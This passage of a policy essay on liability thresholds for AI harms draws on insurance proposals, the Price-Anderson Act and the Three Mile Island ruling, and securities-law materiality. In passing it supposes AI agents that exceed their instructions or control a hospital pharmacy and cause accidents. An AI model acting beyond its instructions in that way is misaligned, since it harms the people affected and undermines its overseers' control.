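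If the developer with $1 billion had to insure the full $5 billion, an insurer that priced the catastrophe risk accurately would charge about $5 million a year for it, before adding its own costs, or about $2.5 million if the developer had B in place. B would then save $2.5 million and cost $1 million, so the developer would buy it, as long as the insurer could check that B was in place and knew how well it worked.

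Insurance would also help with overconfidence. Trout notes that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. In the example, a developer that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 0.04 percent would not buy B even if it had unlimited money. But its insurance premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of that chance.

Trout argues that a liability cap need not encourage recklessness, because bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays and a legislature can improve on the present position by setting its cap well above that amount. Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, but rejects the nuclear bargain. He argues that developers and their private insurers should bear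 the largest risks because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI.

Under exclusive liability, companies other than the developer would stop being liable once harm crossed the threshold. A hospital that carelessly gave an agent control of its pharmacy would be liable for a small accident but not for a critical one. Trout cites research finding that companies using a model can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, which makes this protection less troubling over time. But it still gives a hospital less reason to keep a person watching the agent.

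If a rule with a $1 billion threshold also covers near misses, liability rises less abruptly at the threshold. An accident that stopped at $950 million by luck would count if it could easily have gone much further, so the developer would gain less by disputing the last $50 million. The developer would instead argue about how easily the damage could have grown.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) limits the case for compulsory insurance to catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Insurance is less necessary for small accidents and for accidents that hurt customers, because a company that hurts its customers loses them. Suppose that in the example each dollar of ordinary harm costs the developer 30 cents in damages and another 30 cents in lost business. A then saves $0.6 million and breaks even. Market pressure could therefore make up for some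 of the liability that a high threshold removes. It would not help families like those in the boiler accident, who had never heard of the company that trained the model.

Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper but has an obvious interest in AI insurance. The Trout paper proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, and would bar a developer from setting up its own. A proposal on Lawfare called shared residual liability would go further by making frontier firms liable for any damages from a catastrophe that one of them couldn't pay, which would give competitors a reason to monitor each other.

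### Whether the same precautions prevent small and large harm

All of these results depend on A and B being separate precautions. Suppose instead that the developer's only option were a third precaution, C, which costs $1.2 million and halves all three risks. Under a rule that imposes liability only above $1 billion, the developer would buy C to reduce the risk of the catastrophe. Small accidents would also become rarer, so the threshold would do no harm.

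But if B were also available, the developer would buy B. After costs, it would gain $1.5 million from B and $1.3 million from C, because halving small accidents costs an extra $0.2 million and brings it no benefit. If ordinary law also made it pay 30 percent of the harm below the line, it would gain $1.6 million from C and choose that instead. So ordinary claims that are too weak to make A worth buying can still lead a developer to choose the broader precaution, which is a good reason to insist on a savings clause.

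Insolvency reverses the choice. Under full liability, the developer with $1 billion would gain $0.4 million from A, $0.3 million from C and nothing from B, so it would pick A, which does nothing about the catastrophe.

Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a formal model of products such as self-driving cars, where AI causes ordinary losses and also carries an extreme risk too large for full liability. In the model, charging companies more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can raise social welfare even when it reduces safety research, because it discourages companies from giving the AI too much autonomy. A well-designed liability rule can produce the efficient result if research lowers the AI's general risk, but not if research targets only the extreme risk. In that case, according to the published abstract, regulations limiting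 the extreme risk can perform better.

The example shows why. Damages for small accidents can push a developer towards C, because C reduces small accidents. However large those damages are, they won't give the developer a reason to choose B.

Both this model and Weil's proposal call for heavier liability for ordinary accidents, because those are the ones companies can pay for. The ARCH Act does the opposite. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* gives another reason to doubt the Act's approach. It supports liability without fault for physical harm on several conditions, including that the remaining risk is insurable and doesn't strike everyone at once. Single accidents usually meet that condition, but a catastrophe may not.

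It is uncertain how much precautions against ordinary and catastrophic harm overlap in practice. Limits on what an agent may do without permission, complete records of its actions and a way to stop it quickly would plausibly have helped with both the hospital outage and a large cyberattack. Other precautions are more specific. Checks that stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen do almost nothing to protect a hospital's billing file, and neither do a chatbot's age checks reduce the risk from pathogens. Weil accepts that the cheapest precautions against ordinary harm might not reduce catastrophic risk proportionately, though he sees no strong reason to expect such a mismatch.

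Overlap is probably high for accidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions, since the same fault can do a little damage or a lot, and low for deliberate misuse by someone building a weapon. If so, a threshold would weaken precautions against these accidents less than precautions against weapons. SB 3444, SB 53 and the ARCH Act each set a single threshold for both.

### Liability for what a developer knows

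A developer has to know its risks before it can choose between precautions, but liability can discourage it from finding out what they are. Ramakrishnan explains that plaintiffs can use a company's own tests as evidence that its product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive not to test. The problem is more worrying with AI because the companies that build the largest models are also the ones best able to study them.

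Strict liability doesn't remove the problem, because the developer's main remaining way to avoid paying damages is for victims to fail to prove causation. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, victims will struggle to prove which model it was. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its records can prove it. Strict liability therefore rewards publishing the weights, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, the developer at least has to weigh that reward against the risk that a jury will find the release careless.

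A threshold based on a count would also tempt developers not to connect incidents. Under the ARCH Act, a developer that carefully matched incident reports from all its customers would be compiling the list of 100 deaths that plaintiffs need. Duties to report incidents, such as those in SB 53, counteract this temptation, which is a reason to have them alongside any liability threshold.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone after failing to investigate or disclose the risk. Another suggestion is to make a company's directors personally liable for certain catastrophic harms if the company had hired no independent investigators. This would also be a severity threshold, but it would put at risk the directors' own money, which they otherwise keep when the company goes bankrupt. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any change to liability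 would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision.

### What developers have done so far

The Future of Life Institute says that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. No study seems to have measured whether liability of any kind has changed what AI developers do. The existing evidence is indirect and comes entirely from ordinary law.

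OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, as Ramakrishnan quotes it, rests on having tested the model before release, including tests related to users' mental health, and having published the results. This shows that testing has some value in court, but not that OpenAI tested because it feared being sued. Several developers have also installed safeguards that detect signs of distress in users, but the lawsuits, bad publicity and pressure from state officials came at around the same time, and any of them could explain the safeguards.

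The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week in May 2024 to release its model a day before a rival's. If true, this is evidence that ordinary negligence law does not deter developers, since it applied to OpenAI then as it does now. But no chatbot suit had yet drawn much attention, and a company may well underestimate a risk that has never cost it anything.

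Research on other industries suggests that the publicity around a lawsuit can matter more than the damages. Ramakrishnan cites studies of corporate wrongdoing, some decades old, that found reputational harm was the stronger deterrent, and a 2016 study that found plaintiffs' investigations had helped start car recalls. If AI developers respond the same way, one family's suit that exposed embarrassing internal emails might change their behaviour more than the damages would. A threshold that barred small suits would remove that pressure along with the damages. Nobody knows how a developer would respond to the prospect of paying for a catastrophe, since none of the suits so far concerns harm on that scale.

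## What did a severity threshold do after the Three Mile Island accident?

The closest American precedent for the ARCH Act is a rule for nuclear power plants that Congress adopted in 1966, under which victims of a severe enough accident don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Its one serious test came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down and leaked radioactive gas for several days. An estimated 100,000 people fled, according to AP's *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*. The accident remains the worst at an American commercial reactor, but it fell short of the rule's threshold.

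### The Price-Anderson Act

The rule is part of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the owner of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year for all 95.

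Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the total charge per reactor is a little over six times the yearly one, which makes roughly $15 billion in all. Under the Act, nobody is liable beyond the insurance and these payments, so Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the victims of any larger loss. No American accident has exhausted even the first layer of insurance. Damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed $200 billion, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

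Under the 1966 amendment, reactor owners and their insurers agree by contract to give up certain defences if the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They can then no longer argue that they were careful, that the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm, or that they have immunity as a charity or public body. They also can't argue that a suit came too late if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. Victims must still prove that the accident caused them a loss, and how large it was.

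Without a declaration, victims sue under ordinary law. The threshold is therefore a stricter-rule trigger, like the ARCH Act's.

### The criteria and the accident

The statute requires both a substantial release of radiation beyond the plant and substantial damage outside it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets a criterion for each requirement, and an accident must meet at least one test under each criterion. The rem and the rad are related units of radiation dose, and a millirad is a thousandth of a rad.

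| Test | Level in the regulations | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Release: dose a person off the site received or could have received | 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid or most other organs, 60 to the skin | Highest real whole-body dose probably about 0.075 rem |
| Release: contamination of at least 100 square metres off the site | For beta or gamma radiation, 4 millirads an hour on other people's land | Upper estimates at least six times lower |
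| Damage: deaths or hospitalisations from radiation within 30 days | Five people | None reported |
| Damage: money | $2.5 million for one person, or $5 million in total | No finding, but insurers eventually paid about $71 million |
| Damage: money spread over many people | $5,000 for each of 50 people, and $1 million in total | No finding |

Unlike most severity thresholds, the last test requires a smaller total loss when many people share the loss. The dollar amounts date from 1968 and have since lost almost nine-tenths of their value to inflation.

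The regulations rest on an assumption that an accident is very unlikely to meet the damage criterion without also meeting the release criterion. That would make the release criterion easier to meet, but the Three Mile Island accident did not meet it.

### The ruling of April 1980

In July 1979, before receiving any petition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began considering whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. One reason it gave was that the accident was the most serious so far at a licensed American facility. A staff panel studied the evidence and held a hearing in Harrisburg, where seven people spoke. On April 16, 1980, more than a year after the accident, the Commission ruled that the accident did not qualify.

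The ruling (Federal Register, 1980) relies only on the release criterion. The staff had calculated doses for a person at the spots with the highest recorded radiation, for one who stood outdoors just beyond the site throughout the releases, and for one who kept moving to wherever the radiation was worst. They added a generous margin for measurement error and did not correct for instruments that had read too high. The criterion was still 14 times the upper measurement-based estimate for the whole body and about 1.6 times the one for the skin.

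The Commission said it would not treat the levels as rigid and would have found the criterion met if a reasonable calculation had produced doses in the tens of rem. Lawyers for residents in a class action argued that a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary throughout the weeks of iodine releases would have received a thyroid dose that met the threshold. The Commission answered that no child could have done so.

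The lawyers also argued that it was too early to rule, because the cleanup might release more radiation. The Commission replied that any later release above its limits would be a separate incident. Congress had wanted quick decisions, which was largely why it had barred courts from reviewing them.

The lawyers said that losses were already far above the required level of damage. The Commission made no finding on this. The residents' suits claimed mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, and the Commission thought these almost impossible to estimate before a trial. It also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation. Yet the regulations do count money lost through appropriate steps to avoid exposure, which would seem to include the cost of an evacuation.

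The commissioners said that the accident showed a need to re-examine their own rule, and one of them, Victor Gilinsky, thought its criteria reflected an "outdated and overly relaxed view" of acceptable doses.

### Payments to the people who fled

Insurers had begun paying long before the ruling. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Act lets insurers make emergency payments without asking for a release, so a family could take the money and still sue. This avoids the problem faced by the January family in the boiler example, whose early settlement could bar it from bringing a better claim later.

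In 1981 a class of residents and businesses settled their claims for property damage and economic loss for $25 million, according to *Three Mile Island Litigation*, a page by Berger Montague, the law firm that led the case. The settlement included a $5 million fund for research and education on the accident's health effects, as the Three Mile Island Public Health Fund's *The First Two Years* (1984) explains. The class settled without a declaration and without having to prove carelessness at trial. A declaration might have brought a larger settlement, but there is no way to know.

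Some injury claims settled too. In February 1985 a county judge approved settlements worth $3.3 million in 19 cases, including $1,095,000 for a five-year-old boy. Insurers had already settled about 250 other claims, and they admitted no liability (The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*).

### Two decades of injury suits

About 2,000 people with injury claims remained, many of them with cancer. In 1984 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held that the Price-Anderson Act did not let federal courts hear such cases, so their suits went to a state court. In 1988 Congress changed the Act, and the suits moved back to federal court.

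The missing declaration mattered in two of the disputes that followed. In one, forty-two plaintiffs had sued in Mississippi, where the filing deadline was longer. Judges applied Pennsylvania's two-year limit and dismissed their claims, as Judge McKee recounted for the Third Circuit in 1999. A declaration would have given the plaintiffs three years from when they learned of the injury and its cause, which might have saved some of the claims.

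The defendants also asked for judgment against all the plaintiffs, arguing that they had not breached their duty of care. The district court refused in 1994. If there had been a declaration, the defendants could not have raised the issue at all. In 1995 the Third Circuit also allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages (Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995)).

The suits failed because the plaintiffs could not prove they had received enough radiation to cause cancer. The ten test plaintiffs, whose cases went first, needed expert testimony on dose to link their tumours to the accident. After hearings in 1995 and 1996, District Judge Sylvia Rambo found most of this testimony scientifically unreliable and excluded it. She then gave judgment for the defendants against the ten and all the other plaintiffs.

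In 1999 the Third Circuit upheld the decision against the ten plaintiffs but revived the other cases, because those plaintiffs had a right to have their own claims heard. However, the deadline for gathering evidence had passed, and the remaining plaintiffs had no better proof of dose. On December 3, 2002, Judge Nygaard wrote in *In re TMI Cases Consolidated II* that they were "stuck with the record" and upheld judgment against them.

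One of the families, the Kollers, had sued in 1986 over the deformed feet of a daughter born in August 1979. By the time the litigation ended, she had played college basketball. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission figures, the insurers spent a total of about $71 million on claims and litigation over the accident.

### Did the threshold work?

Defenders of the ruling can point to the committee behind the 1966 amendment, which saw no pressing need for special procedures in accidents that ordinary tort law could handle. Radiation doses were low. According to the American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, people within ten miles received an average of 8 millirem, about the same as a chest X-ray, and no one received more than 100 millirem (0.1 rem). Many of the economic claims were paid under ordinary law within about two years. The injury plaintiffs lost on causation,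 which they would have had to prove anyway.

The critics' best evidence is that insurers paid about fourteen times the $5 million that the damage test required. The release criterion made the radiation dose decisive, even though a shopkeeper who lost a week's trade in the evacuation lost the same amount whether the dose at the plant's fence was 20 rem or 0.1 rem. A declaration was also meant to speed up compensation, but the Commission took more than a year to refuse one. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) presents the group's attempt to change the outcome as an effort to help people harmed by the accident.

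Both sides have a point, but about different victims. A dose test makes sense for radiation injuries, because a high dose also makes causation easier to prove, which leaves fault as the main obstacle to remove. Dose was the wrong measure for economic losses, and the victims who had them did fairly well only because the insurers chose to pay and settle.

The low dose is disputed. A Columbia University study in 1990 concluded that exposure was too low to explain the lung cancer and leukaemia cases near the plant. Stephen Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina later used the same data and found higher cancer rates downwind, though Wing conceded that this did not prove a larger release. If the release was larger, the residents may have been denied the declaration and lost their court cases because of the same underestimate.

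### Attempts to change the criteria

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had petitioned the Commission in July 1979 on behalf of five residents, asking it to declare an extraordinary occurrence and to change its criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) describes three alternatives that the Commission proposed in 1985. Two would have cut the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5 and replaced estimates of property damage with facts that officials could count quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. The other would have used a single test, which a large enough release would meet without proof of damage.

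Of the ten commenters who took a position on changing the criteria, two state agencies wanted a change and eight commenters did not. Those eight represented about 21 organisations, many of them utilities. They argued that the criteria were sound and that the Commission had struggled in 1980 because the accident wasn't serious enough. One utility official had earlier warned that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might make cover hard to get.

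In October 2000 the Commission withdrew the proposal and denied the petition, 21 years after receiving it. It reasoned that a dose of 5 rem would not normally make anyone ill, and that a single test would conflict with the statute. It had earlier held that damage was almost impossible to estimate in time, but it now thought that experts could do this and that the $5 million test would probably be met well before the test for injuries. This change weakens part of its explanation for making no finding in 1980, but not the ruling itself, which rested on the dose. In 2021 the Commission told Congress that the Act needed no major changes.

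### How the ARCH Act differs

A regulator decides whether a nuclear accident meets the severity threshold, and its decision binds every court, whereas under the ARCH Act each court would decide for itself. A single ruling costs less, and victims don't have to prove the size of the disaster in their own cases. But an error affects everyone, and nobody can appeal. At Three Mile Island, the agency that made the ruling had also licensed and supervised the plant.

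The Commission is supposed to decide early whether a nuclear accident meets the threshold. It can act on damage that will probably occur, and if it publishes a notice seeking information and then neither rules nor extends the deadline within 90 days, the accident does not qualify. The ARCH Act has no such deadline and counts only deaths that have already happened. It can count deaths over twelve months, whereas the Commission's staff treated the Three Mile Island accident as over on May 9, 1979, when releases had fallen back to normal limits.

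The nuclear criteria cover both the radiation released and the harm it caused, and their damage levels are far lower, at five people in hospital or $5 million, compared with 100 deaths or $1 billion. AI has no agreed equivalent of a radiation dose. A test based on consequences alone, like the ARCH Act's, avoids the shopkeeper's problem but doesn't help injury plaintiffs prove causation. The ARCH Act also doesn't require insurance, which paid the evacuees within days. Trout's proposal for AI does borrow the nuclear insurance requirement.

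If an AI agent caused an accident like Three Mile Island today, the deaths, injuries and property damage off the site would fall far short of the ARCH Act's thresholds. But a ruined reactor and a mass evacuation would arguably count as disruption of critical infrastructure, for which the Act sets no minimum, so the people who fled might not have to prove carelessness.

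## What has securities law learned from the materiality test?

The nuclear regulator set its severity threshold in rems and dollars, and the dose figure decided the Three Mile Island ruling. American securities law also sets a threshold for claims, but for fifty years courts and regulators have refused to put a number on it. An investor can sue over a false or missing statement only if it was material, meaning it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. An investor who can't prove materiality has no claim, however dishonest the statement was.

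The main rule is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, made under a 1934 statute. It bans untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule doesn't define "material". The Supreme Court first defined it in a case about a related SEC rule on the documents companies send shareholders before a vote.

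### How the Supreme Court defined it

In 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries from the founder and his family and put five of its own nominees on TSC's board of ten. The board then agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). TSC's shareholders had to approve the sale, so the two companies sent them a joint document recommending it. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document left out that National's president now chaired TSC's board, as well as a letter in which an investment bank valued National's warrants at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25.

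The price of the warrants affected how good the deal looked. At market prices in November 1969, holders of TSC's common stock stood to receive 22 percent more than their shares were worth, but with the warrants at $3.50, the premium fell to 2 percent. An appeals court held that the omissions were material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider them important.

In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected that test as too easy to meet. Companies that feared liability for every small omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would not help them vote. The Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

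The case was six and a half years old when the Court ruled, and the Court did not say whether the letter met this test. TSC and National argued that the price of TSC's shares had already risen because of the deal. Measured from early October, the premium was 14 percent even with the warrants at $3.50. The Court thought a trial should decide whether the gap between 14 and 22 percent would have mattered to shareholders, because judges may settle materiality without a trial only when reasonable minds could not differ.

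Twelve years later the Court applied the same definition to share trading. Basic Incorporated, which made materials for the steel industry, had been discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering since 1976. It publicly denied this three times in 1977 and 1978, then accepted an offer of $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to set a fixed point at which merger talks become material. The company, Basic, had argued that talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure, and several appeals courts had accepted this rule. Its supporters said that managers could follow it easily and keep their talks secret, and that investors would not get excited about deals that later fell through. The Court found that none of these reasons explained why talks became important to investors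 only at the moment of agreement. Any test that lets one fact settle the matter, the justices wrote, "must necessarily be overinclusive or under-inclusive". They also quoted an advisory committee that had warned the SEC against looking for a numerical formula.

Courts must instead weigh the probability of the merger against its magnitude. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and a buyer is considering an offer of $32. If the deal has a 10 percent chance of going through, the talks are worth $1.20 a share, or 6 percent of the price. The same company is 95 percent sure of selling a warehouse for a profit of 10 cents a share, which is worth less than half of 1 percent of the price. The merger talks are probably material and the warehouse sale probably isn't, even though the sale is far more likely to happen. If the odds of the merger rise to 40 percent, the talks are worth $4.80 a share,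 but under the rule Basic wanted, the company could still have lied about them without liability.

The Court pointed judges to evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers, the size of the two companies and the likely premium, and did not tell them to do this multiplication.

The Supreme Court also rejected the appeals court's view that talks become material once a company denies them. The justices reasoned that a false statement about something insignificant gives investors no claim, so an investor has to prove both dishonesty and materiality.

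The next proposed threshold was statistical significance. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy whose nasal products brought in about 70 percent of its product revenue, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. The company received reports that users were losing their sense of smell and did not disclose them. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material unless they were statistically significant, meaning too numerous to attribute to chance. Three federal appeals courts had taken that view (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

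The argument had some force, since colds can also take away people's sense of smell and a few reports prove little. But in March 2011 the Supreme Court rejected it unanimously. The Court reasoned that investors would sometimes act on weaker evidence of harm, as doctors and regulators often do. Courts therefore have to look at the source, content and context of the reports, as Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* explains. The context hurt Matrixx, which had put out a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam when it had done no studies on loss of smell. Companies still don't have to disclose every report of a side effect, and statistical significance remains relevant, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

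### The 5 percent rule of thumb

Accountants face the question of materiality far more often than judges do, because they have to decide which errors in a company's accounts are worth correcting. By the 1990s, many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 percent was immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as senior managers taking money.

This also gave managers a limit to stay under. In a 1998 speech quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt complained that some companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as too small to matter.

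The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) opens with a company whose errors together overstate its profit by 4 percent. Its managers and auditor conclude that they can leave the accounts alone because the total is below 5 percent. The SEC's staff disagreed. They accepted the 5 percent threshold as a first step in judging materiality, but found no basis in law or in the accounting literature for relying on it alone.

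Take a company that earned $100 million and reports $102 million. The error is only 2 percent. But suppose the company earned $101 million the year before, analysts expected $101 million, its bank can call in a loan if profit drops below $101 million, and its executives get bonuses at the same figure. The 2 percent then hides a fall in profit, a missed forecast and a broken loan agreement, and it pays out bonuses nobody earned. All four are on the bulletin's list of nine reasons why a small error may be material. The other five are that the error

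- turns a loss into a profit,
- concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role,
- affects compliance with regulations,
- conceals an unlawful transaction, or
- involves something the company could have measured precisely.

The bulletin also deals with managers who deliberately keep errors just below the threshold. An intentional error isn't automatically material, but the intention is evidence that it matters, because a manager who deliberately moves profit by 4.9 percent presumably thinks investors will notice the difference. Federal law also requires public companies to keep reasonably accurate books, and the staff warned that small deliberate misstatements can break that law even if they are immaterial. So the company has a duty even when an error is immaterial, although investors can't sue over such an error under Rule 10b-5.

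Securities law also needs a rule for combining errors. Companies must judge each error separately and then consider all of them together, and they can't excuse a large overstatement of revenue because an equal overstatement of expenses offsets it. Errors can also build up from year to year. If a company that earns $100 million overstates its inventory by another $4 million every year, each year's profit is only 4 percent too high. After five years the inventory figure is $20 million too high, and correcting it at once would remove a fifth of that year's profit. Later SEC guidance requires companies to measure an error by its effect on the current year's results and by the total that has built up.

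Lynn Turner, then the SEC's chief accountant, said that the bulletin introduced nothing new. Lawyers still expected it to raise costs, and Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* predicted higher audit bills. The bulletin remains in force. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts told an SEC advisory committee that year that the bulletin had held up well, though one of them was Turner, who had designed it.

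### How companies classify their errors

If an error in past accounts is material, the company must restate the accounts and publicly warn investors not to rely on the old ones. If it is immaterial, the company can leave it uncorrected, revise the old figures in its next report or record the whole correction in the current year's accounts. These options all attract less attention than a restatement, so managers have a reason to conclude that an error is immaterial.

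Correspondence between companies and the SEC shows how managers argue about materiality. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, a 2019 study by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examined the explanations companies gave in response to 108 SEC letters about errors they had disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The companies had classed the errors as immaterial, but in half the cases the error had changed at least one period's earnings by 23.7 percent or more, and in three-quarters it had changed them by at least 7.9 percent.

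Companies can sometimes reasonably treat an error above 5 percent of earnings as immaterial. If a company barely breaks even one year, a trivial error can be a quarter of its earnings. Unusually low earnings accounted for about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5 percent. But when Acito and colleagues compared those periods with others at the same company, they found that between 17 and 26 percent of the claims of unusually low results were suspect. The SEC challenged none of those claims and only about 16 percent of the companies' explanations overall.

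The sample probably overstates the size of a typical "immaterial" error, because the SEC tends to ask about the difficult cases. Companies may also have improved their reasoning after the SEC's letter. Even so, the SEC's staff accepted errors several times larger than the old rule of thumb allowed.

Auditors don't simply apply 5 percent either. Six of the eight largest audit firms expect, suggest or require it as the starting point in their manuals. But *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, found from the audit regulator's figures that the amounts auditors choose also depend on a company's revenue and assets.

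Managers' pay seems to affect how they class an error. Some companies have clawback provisions, which let them take back executives' pay after a restatement but, at the time of Professor Rachel Thompson's research, not after a revision. In *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), a summary of that research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Thompson reports that 45 percent of the revisions in the sample met at least one criterion for materiality or exceeded a customary numerical limit. Companies with clawbacks reported 70.1 percent of their material errors as revisions, compared with 26.8 percent at companies without them.

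The gap was wider when an error met fewer of the criteria, which would have made the choice easier to defend, and when more of the chief executive's pay depended on performance. Companies with clawbacks may differ from the others in ways the study did not account for, but one would expect both patterns if managers were protecting their pay. In the three days around the announcement, share prices reacted to these material revisions much as they did to trivial ones, but over the whole month they did significantly worse after the material ones, so investors seem to have noticed eventually.

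Small errors can also be a sign of larger ones. *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2021) examined 3,559 corrections of errors that managers had classed as immaterial between October 2008 and December 2015. Companies that made such corrections were more likely to report further errors, including material ones, and to disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls. In Eller College of Management's *Immaterial Errors Point to Control Deficiencies* (2021), one of the researchers said that immaterial errors predict such problems at least as well as formal restatements do.

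Over the same years, corrections of immaterial errors rose from 4 percent to over 10 percent, while corrections of material errors fell from 3.2 percent to 1.5 percent. According to Eller College's account, this is consistent with managers catching problems early. Thompson's results suggest that some managers were also relabelling serious errors as immaterial, but the totals alone don't show how many managers did each.

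According to Grant Thornton's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Assessing Materiality*, quiet revisions made up about 76 percent of all restatements by 2020, and in 2022 the SEC's staff reported that some companies' analyses seemed biased towards quiet revisions because they relied too heavily on qualitative arguments. The 1999 bulletin had listed qualitative factors to catch small errors that mattered, but some companies had learned to use qualitative arguments to excuse large errors.

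### The SEC's rule on cyber incidents

In 2023 the SEC voted three to two to apply the same test to hacking. A public company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule sets no minimum number of stolen records or dollars lost.

The SEC first proposed that companies also report unrelated incidents that were immaterial individually but material together. It dropped this requirement, which JD Supra calls difficult to apply, after the proposal proved too vague. Under the final rule, an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", and Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes that this still makes companies combine incidents in some circumstances.

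AI legislators have mostly chosen one of the extremes that the SEC avoided, either a single incident, as in California, or a twelve-month total, as in the ARCH Act. Under the SEC's wording, four hospital groups that installed the same faulty update would plausibly have suffered one series of related failures. A suicide and a medication error would not be related unless a court thought that using the same model was enough. This wording would avoid some strange results at either extreme, but lawyers would argue about what "related" means.

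The four days start only when a company decides that an incident is material, so it could gain time by deciding slowly. The SEC tried to prevent this by giving examples of unreasonable delay. These include postponing the board committee meeting that would make the decision, and loosening the company's own criteria or deadlines to justify waiting, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*.

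At first, some companies reported too readily. In May 2024 the SEC told companies in guidance to use the mandatory heading only for material incidents and to report others under a voluntary one. Between May and July it sent 14 letters, and in many it asked why a company had used the mandatory heading for an incident that was immaterial or that the company had not yet assessed, according to Debevoise (2025).

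Most companies that disclose cybersecurity incidents now use the voluntary heading. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024, with 26 using the voluntary heading and 15 the mandatory one. A tracker from ComplianceHub (2026), a less established source, lists 50 voluntary filings and 29 mandatory ones over two years.

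A company can therefore disclose an incident early without deciding whether it has passed the threshold. In March 2026 the medical device maker Stryker announced an incident under the voluntary heading and said it had not yet determined whether the effect would be material. In June the bank holding company River Financial used the mandatory heading and then amended its filing three times in five weeks, according to the filings guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*. Twenty-nine mandatory reports in two years is few for the whole American stock market. The reason may be that few incidents are material, or that companies judge their own incidents as generously as they judge their accounting errors, but the filings don't show which explanation is right.

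### Choosing between a number and a judgment

A fixed number lets people know in advance which side of a threshold they fall on. An auditor can work out 5 percent of profit in a minute, and an insurer can set a price for a risk that starts at $1 billion. But people change their behaviour to land on the side they prefer, as the companies Levitt described did with their earnings and injured drivers did with their medical bills. A fixed number can also give the wrong answer when nobody is gaming it, because a 2 percent error can matter more than a 6 percent one.

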